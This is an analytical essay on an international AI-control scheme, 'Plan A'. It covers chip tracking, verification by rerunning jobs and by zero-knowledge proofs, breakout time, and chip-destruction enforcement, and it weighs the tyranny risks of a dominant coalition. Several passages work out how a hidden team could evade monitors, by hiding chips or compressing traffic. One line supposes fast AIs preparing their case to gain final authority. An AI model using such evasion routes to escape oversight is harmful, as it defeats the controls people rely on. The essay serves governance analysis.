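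A team of emulations would be even harder to build without the coalition's knowledge. djbinder estimates that 50 emulations would need between 500,000 and 2 million H100 chips. But if better methods let a fast team run on a university's computers, the coalition would have to watch almost everybody.

Both main members need a reason to join. Plan A assumes that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, doubts that China's leaders would see it that way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps 8 months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. If China doesn't expect to lose, it may not accept one of the most invasive treaties in history. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

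That reply shows that one side will usually want an agreement, but both sides have to want it. The best moment for one may be when neither side is sure who is ahead. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules would be easier to achieve than a deal and would make one more likely.

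The members also have to stay roughly equal after they join. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and the American one grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. In Plan A, the members therefore limit AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them can monitor, and cap it at one doubling a year.

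### Noticing a hidden team

A team at *s* = 100 that goes unnoticed for 30 days gains 8.2 subjective years before the overseer begins to decide what to do. Annual inspections might be adequate for a slow weapons programme, but they would come far too late for such a team.

Chip controls can give inspectors more time by making the hidden team slower. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the coalition could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that nobody can easily hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. Suppose that a country's whole stock of chips would support a team at *s* = 100, and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes. A hidden team then has these speeds:

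| Share of the country's chips that it hides | Hidden team's speed | Time it needs for a year of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 10% | 32 | 12 days |
| 1.5% | 12 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 115 days |

With 1.5% of the chips, the team can do one year of work in 30 unnoticed days instead of 8.2. The last row matches the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's 80% range.

The project estimates that a hidden programme with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The square-root rule gives a similar answer, since work that takes one year with all the chips would take about eight years with 1.5% of them. But Plan A makes the declared laboratories publish nearly all of their research, and a few good ideas from it could save the hidden team years.

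80,000 Hours reports that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology would take one or two years to get ready.

Inspectors must also check what the declared chips are doing. To do this, they could limit how much data each rack of chips can exchange with the others. Answering customers' queries takes a few megabytes a second, but training a large model requires the racks to exchange far more. At 10 megabytes a second, one update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day to leave a rack. Compression could help cheaters a great deal, so this limit would slow secret training but not rule it out.

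Inspectors could also record the traffic and rerun a random sample of jobs to see whether they get the same results. Rerunning one job in a thousand would often miss small breaches but would almost certainly catch a large research programme. The chance of catching a team is about 10% if it runs 100 forbidden jobs, 63% if it runs 1,000, and 99% if it runs 5,000.

Rerunning a job on the inspectors' own machines could expose a company's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, may avoid this by showing that a result came from an approved program without revealing the model. In small experiments, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. If inspectors asked for a proof of only one output in a billion, that would add 0.1% to the computing bill. However, longer texts might multiply this added cost, and errors in such systems have sometimes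 let people produce accepted proofs of false claims.

### Keeping a safe distance from danger

Plan A lets other countries and companies catch up with the leaders, so no member has a 60-day lead to rely on if another cheats. Safety then depends on how much more work it would take to get from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one.

Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for the time needed to get from a permitted level of capability to a dangerous one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. One proposal from September 2026 would apply the same idea to AI by setting the permitted level so that a skilled team would need two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, so a target of three years is meant to provide at least one in practice.

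At *s* = 100, two calendar years of warning require a margin of 200 years of research between the permitted level and the danger. If a hidden team works at only 12 times normal speed, the same warning requires 24 years of research. The coalition would also have to lower its limits when methods improved. If a new algorithm needed only a quarter of the computing power for the same research, the square-root rule implies that breakout time would halve. The coalition might then have to delete models that people already use, and it couldn't recall any that had been released for public download.

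The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Shulman's paper, would go further. It wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and then use it to halt that development internationally. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer. The halt would bar everyone from accelerated AI research, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

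A halt restricts the research itself, so a hidden team has fewer discoveries to copy. But it also requires governments to control what scientists study and publish, which Plan A avoids. And if everyone else stops, even a slow hidden team will eventually get far ahead. Under Plan A, a hidden team has to catch up with declared laboratories that keep improving. The AI Futures Project doesn't think this settles the matter. In a discussion of the scenario, one of its writers called a full shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

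Neither plan can wait forever. Treaties break down, and *Introducing Plan A* cites the New START nuclear treaty, which expired in 2026. Hidden projects also get easier as chips and algorithms improve. Plan A lets its pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, but these pressures would make each extra year more dangerous.

### Stopping a violator before it wins

The work that a violator can do before the coalition stops it depends on the whole delay:

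work done = *s* × (days to notice + days to decide + days to act)

At *s* = 100, three procedures would give these results:

| Procedure | Notice | Decide | Act | Work the violator does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly inspection, then negotiation | 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | 14 years |
| Continuous monitoring, then negotiation | 1 day | 14 days | 7 days | 6 years |
| Continuous monitoring and an automatic pause | 1 day | None | 1 day | 200 days |

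The coalition should therefore pause a suspect team first and argue about it afterwards. Under this rule, every false alarm halts an innocent team's work. If monitors check 200 sites a day and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, this will happen about seven times a year. A mistaken pause of a few days is tolerable, but people should confirm a breach before the coalition does anything it can't undo.

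Plan A's last resort is to destroy chips. The 80,000 Hours interview describes two ways to make this possible without a war. The United States and China could each hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. They could also build those centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

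The threat would cover only chips installed after the deal. If the deal collapses after some years, Kokotajlo expects the world to have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power by then. By the square-root rule, a new race would be 3 to 10 times as fast as the one the deal stopped. Destroying the new chips would return both countries roughly to where they started.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for this kind of enforcement. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous advance in AI may be visible only to experts who disagree with one another. A country could also destroy the chips for unrelated reasons, such as economic advantage. Suppose two economies are the same size, and AI produces 40% of one and 20% of the other. If both lose their chips, the second economy will be a third larger than the first. The second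 country's leaders might find that tempting, and the first country's leaders would know this before they signed.

The critique mainly objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose rules are supposed to settle disputes without relying on raw power. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present one.

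The critique is right that this gap matters, especially for fast teams, which could start using a disputed method long before the presidents agreed on it. Keeping a disputed method banned until both countries approve it would help, and neither would need a casting vote. Either country could then block harmless research or demand something in return for its consent, but the delay would at least keep the danger from growing while they argued. Accusations of cheating need a different procedure because someone has to establish the facts. Joint inspectors could do that if both sides had agreed beforehand what evidence would count.

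### What exists so far

No arrangement in 2026 gave anyone the power to stop a fast team. In July, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter saying they wanted their government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 people had signed the letter. He was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it, because their stated plans had until recently been to race.

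On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and sets no speed limit, so under Gan's model it would not slow the race.

In late September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, as Reuters and Axios reported. The channel could speed up responses to incidents. But a country would probably not use it to report its own secret project, and a dialogue doesn't give either side the right to inspect the other's data centres. Both countries would still have to agree on what counts as a breach and who may look for one.

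### Who restrains the coalition?

A coalition strong enough to impose rules on every fast team may also be strong enough to impose them on the public permanently. Shulman sees this risk in his own proposal. Groups of emulations with stable, shared values would make a singleton easier to form, which would reduce the danger of uncontrolled competition but increase that of a singleton with terrible values. He notes that a government could assign a copy of an emulation to monitor each resident.

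The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why past tyrannies did not last. Leaders died, and successors such as Khrushchev and Deng changed course. Free countries also showed people that life could be better elsewhere. Technology could remove the problem of succession, and a world government would leave no free countries for comparison. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. Saved copies of loyal officials make his concern about succession worse, because a regime could keep restoring them forever.

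*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, extends the argument to AI. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed set of values unchanged, and AI systems could run institutions that pursue those values. The paper argues that such institutions could last for millions of years. They could enforce good values as easily as bad ones, but a public that later changed its mind might have no way to correct the institutions.

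Mutual inspection does little about this danger. It protects the American and Chinese governments from each other, but it doesn't protect the public if the two cooperate. In a comment on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one reader argued that every plan that spreads power has a similar version that concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries the plan out, and that they would always have reason to choose that version.

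Privacy is an example. Under Plan A, governments could technically read most of what people ask AI systems, because almost all of those requests would be processed in monitored data centres. According to the critique, the plan caps guaranteed deletion of customers' data at 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, but allows up to 100 billion without that protection. Guaranteed privacy might therefore cover about a millionth of the total. One author replied that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and without its ban on openly releasing advanced models. If that is right, the coalition should give up the extra surveillance before it begins, since governments rarely surrender such powers later.

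Under Plan A, laboratories also publish how they train their models, so outsiders can look for hidden loyalties, and many companies in several countries reach the same level of capability. The AI Futures Project argues that an open race would be worse, because one to three companies could end up with most of the power. These safeguards would make abuse easier to see, but they wouldn't necessarily let anyone stop it.

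A coalition could go further by giving some of its power to outsiders. Its authority could expire every two years unless, say, five of seven smaller countries voted to renew it. Those countries could also hold keys that the inspectors' equipment needs to keep sending data to the two governments. The major powers may refuse such terms, and an expiry date creates a serious risk that the race will restart if a vote fails. The coalition could reduce that risk by keeping the limit on speed in force for a year while its members negotiate a replacement.

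The end of Plan A is harder to reverse. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and people begin to trust AIs in 2039. Around 2040, once experts are very confident that AIs are aligned, governments give them final authority over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, though human leaders still make everyday policy. Two years is a short time for a public to understand and accept such a change, while AIs at *s* = 100 would experience it as two centuries in which to prepare their case. An overseer worried about drift should want this decision to take much longer.

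Whether a dominant coalition is worth the risk of tyranny depends on the alternative. Suppose an open race has a 15% chance of ending in extinction and a coalition would reduce that to 5%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the coalition is better only if its chance of becoming a tyranny, given that humanity survives, is below about 10.5%. If the race would also produce a tyranny in 5% of the cases where humanity survived, the limit rises to 15%. A coalition that prevents most catastrophes can therefore still be worse than the race if nobody can remove it. The percentages are invented, but they show why safeguards against abuse are as important as chip counts.

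### When one country stays outside

Members that slow down together don't lose their leads over one another. If the rival in the running example joined and stopped whenever the team did, the team could take all four 14-day stops, or even forty, and still be 60 days ahead. The members' discoveries would come later, though, and they would bear the cost of monitoring.

Governments in a coalition can check one another's chips far more easily than one another's ideas. In a discussion of the scenario hosted by the AI Futures Project, a commenter asked what would keep a deal stable once both governments knew how to build superintelligence on very little hardware. Chip inspections would no longer reassure anyone, because either government could break the deal in secret. The coalition would have to rely on both being too afraid of the result to try.

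If a country refuses to join, the outcome depends mostly on how many chips it has. Suppose the coalition's chips could support a team at *s* = 100, but its members accept a cap of 10. By the square-root rule, an outsider with half as many chips could run at about 71 and would erase a 60-day lead in roughly 99 days. An outsider with 1% as many could run at only 10, so it would never catch up unless it stole or discovered better methods. In that case, the coalition can keep its cap without attacking anyone, as long as it prevents the outsider from getting more chips.
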